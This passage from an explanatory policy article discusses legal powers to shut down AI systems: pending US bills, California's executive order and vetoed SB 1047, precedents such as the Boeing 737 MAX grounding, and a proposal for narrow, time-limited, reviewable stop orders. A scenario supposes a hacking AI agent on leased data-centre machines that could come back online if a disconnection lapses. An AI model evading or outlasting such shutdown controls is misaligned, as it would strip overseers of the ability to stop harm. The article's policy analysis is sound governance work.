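Hall reported that the bill was still in committee on September 15. On November 12 Feldgoise and colleagues listed it among recent proposals, with Senate bill 5417 and a second House bill, from Representative Kean. Some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require developers to have the means to carry one out. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

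California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18, 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. An executive order mainly directs the state's own agencies, so imposing a general duty on private developers would normally still require a statute. Newsom vetoed a bill of that kind, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a training run, the model and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance when they would do so. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

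### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The main argument for giving a public authority the power to order a stop is that companies may be unwilling to stop their own systems. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested mandatory kill switches. A public authority could also give orders to several firms that have no contract with one another, which a voluntary group like the one that fought the Conficker worm couldn't do.

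Aviation is the best precedent. In March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The agency lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez points out that AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, investigation, repair and conditional return. But the agency was also the last major regulator to ground the plane, two days after China's, so a regulator with the power to order a stop may not use it promptly.

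Critics' first concern is that a government that can switch off an AI service could use the power against a company it dislikes or a service its opponents rely on. China's measures make this concern concrete. They require providers to stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct violations. Perez describes the rules as built to control information.

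Officials can also be wrong, especially when they must decide before the facts are clear. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension as too broad because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A mistaken order to stop a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and utilities within minutes, and their staff might have no manual system ready.

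These are good reasons to restrict the power, but they don't show that governments would leave AI running if there were no statute. In June, the US government had no AI stop law, yet it caused a worldwide withdrawal with an order it didn't publish and without disclosing a finding. Refusing to legislate leaves officials to improvise with powers written for other purposes, with only the safeguards those powers include.

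### Duties, deadlines and review

Perez proposes a narrower power. Whoever controls one of the six stop sites would have to maintain a working way to stop an agent there and use it when lawfully ordered. Before an agent went into service, the firms involved would agree on a binding plan for interrupting it. A supervising agency could then order a specified activity interrupted, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. It could give that order to companies that run computing services, host models or carry agents' requests.

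Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary
- state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met

Anyone affected could get a prompt review. Hospitals, banks and utilities would separately have to keep a minimum service going during an interruption.

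In the Brown University scenario, where a hacking agent runs on leased machines in a shared data centre, the agency could order the operator to disconnect those machines for, say, 72 hours, while other customers stayed online. To extend the order, the agency would have to produce new evidence that the agent was still dangerous. In the meantime, the firm leasing the machines could argue that the agency had identified the wrong machines.

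The latch should not release when the order expires, or the agent could come back online if the order were renewed late. After expiry, the operator would no longer have a legal duty to keep the machines disconnected, but a named person would still have to decide to reconnect them.

Perez would also give the agency better evidence. Deployers would see the results of the provider's safety tests and report serious incidents to the authorities and the provider at the same time. Under the EU's current text, deployers inform the provider first. If a deployer made a credible report, the authorities would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

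The proposal still needs an agency with enough technical staff to judge an emergency at night, and few governments have one. The agency's orders would also bind only companies under its country's jurisdiction. If the agent's program runs in one country and its model in another, two governments may have to issue orders, and Perez's survey includes nothing that would oblige the second to follow the first.
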